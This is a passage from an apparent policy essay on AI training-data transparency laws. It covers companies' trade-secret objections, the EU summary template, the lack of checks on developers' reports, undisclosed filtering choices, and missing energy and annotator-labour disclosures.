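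### Trade secrets, cost and reports nobody checks

Companies object that disclosure helps their rivals. This is a reasonable objection to publishing the detailed mixture of data, which affects quality and takes many experiments to find. Energy figures can also help rivals. Someone who knows that a training run took 90 GWh on H100 chips can estimate that it used about 10²⁶ operations, then use the model's test results to judge how efficient the developer's methods are. But Anthropic volunteered an upper limit on the computation for most of its 2026 models, and Meta has published GPU-hours for years. Publishing a rounded energy figure would probably do a company little harm, especially some months after release. It is harder to justify keeping the names of crawled websites secret, because their owners can see the crawler in their server logs.

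The EU summary also seems manageable to prepare. The blank template is about six pages long, and small companies have lighter duties. Pleias, a French start-up, got the best grades in the Dublin lab's tracker. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because a corpus of openly licensed text is easier to document than thousands of private deals. Still, a company that can collect and filter more than 10 trillion tokens must already have a list of the domains they came from. The larger burden is legal risk, because a candid summary can help a copyright owner sue, as the documentation of Books3 did.

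The most serious objection is that nobody checks the reports. The AI Office can verify that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but the European Commission has ruled out checking individual works. If a company left out an embarrassing dataset, the office might never notice. In place of regular audits, whistleblowers or court cases that force companies to produce their records could expose the omission. Researchers can also test some claims from outside, as Takase and Honda did for the mix of languages.

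*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article on Tech Policy Press, defends the summary requirement as "our best chance to get a glimpse" of the data, despite the template's shortcomings. But Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a list of contents won't make companies accountable while the practices and reasons behind a dataset stay hidden. The evidence on filtering supports Orr. C4's makers could have named Common Crawl as their source without revealing that a word list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English. The EU template covers how developers remove illegal content but expressly excludes the choices they make to improve a model's abilities, which would include most quality filters.

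### What companies can still keep private

None of these laws requires developers to publish the energy or water used to train a particular model, or the electricity the model uses per answer. EU officials can ask for the energy used in training, and data centre operators report totals for their buildings, but nobody has to publish how the two relate. Mistral's life-cycle assessment and Google's figure for a median prompt were voluntary, and each company chose what to count.

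The rules require almost no disclosure about annotators. The EU template has one free-text box for several kinds of data not covered elsewhere, including datasets that people label for the developer. OpenAI's entry for GPT-6 Astra mentions unnamed vendors and "experienced professionals" who helped create examples of office work. Neither the template nor California's law requires developers to report how many people did this work, which countries they live in, what they earned or whether any of them had to read violent material.
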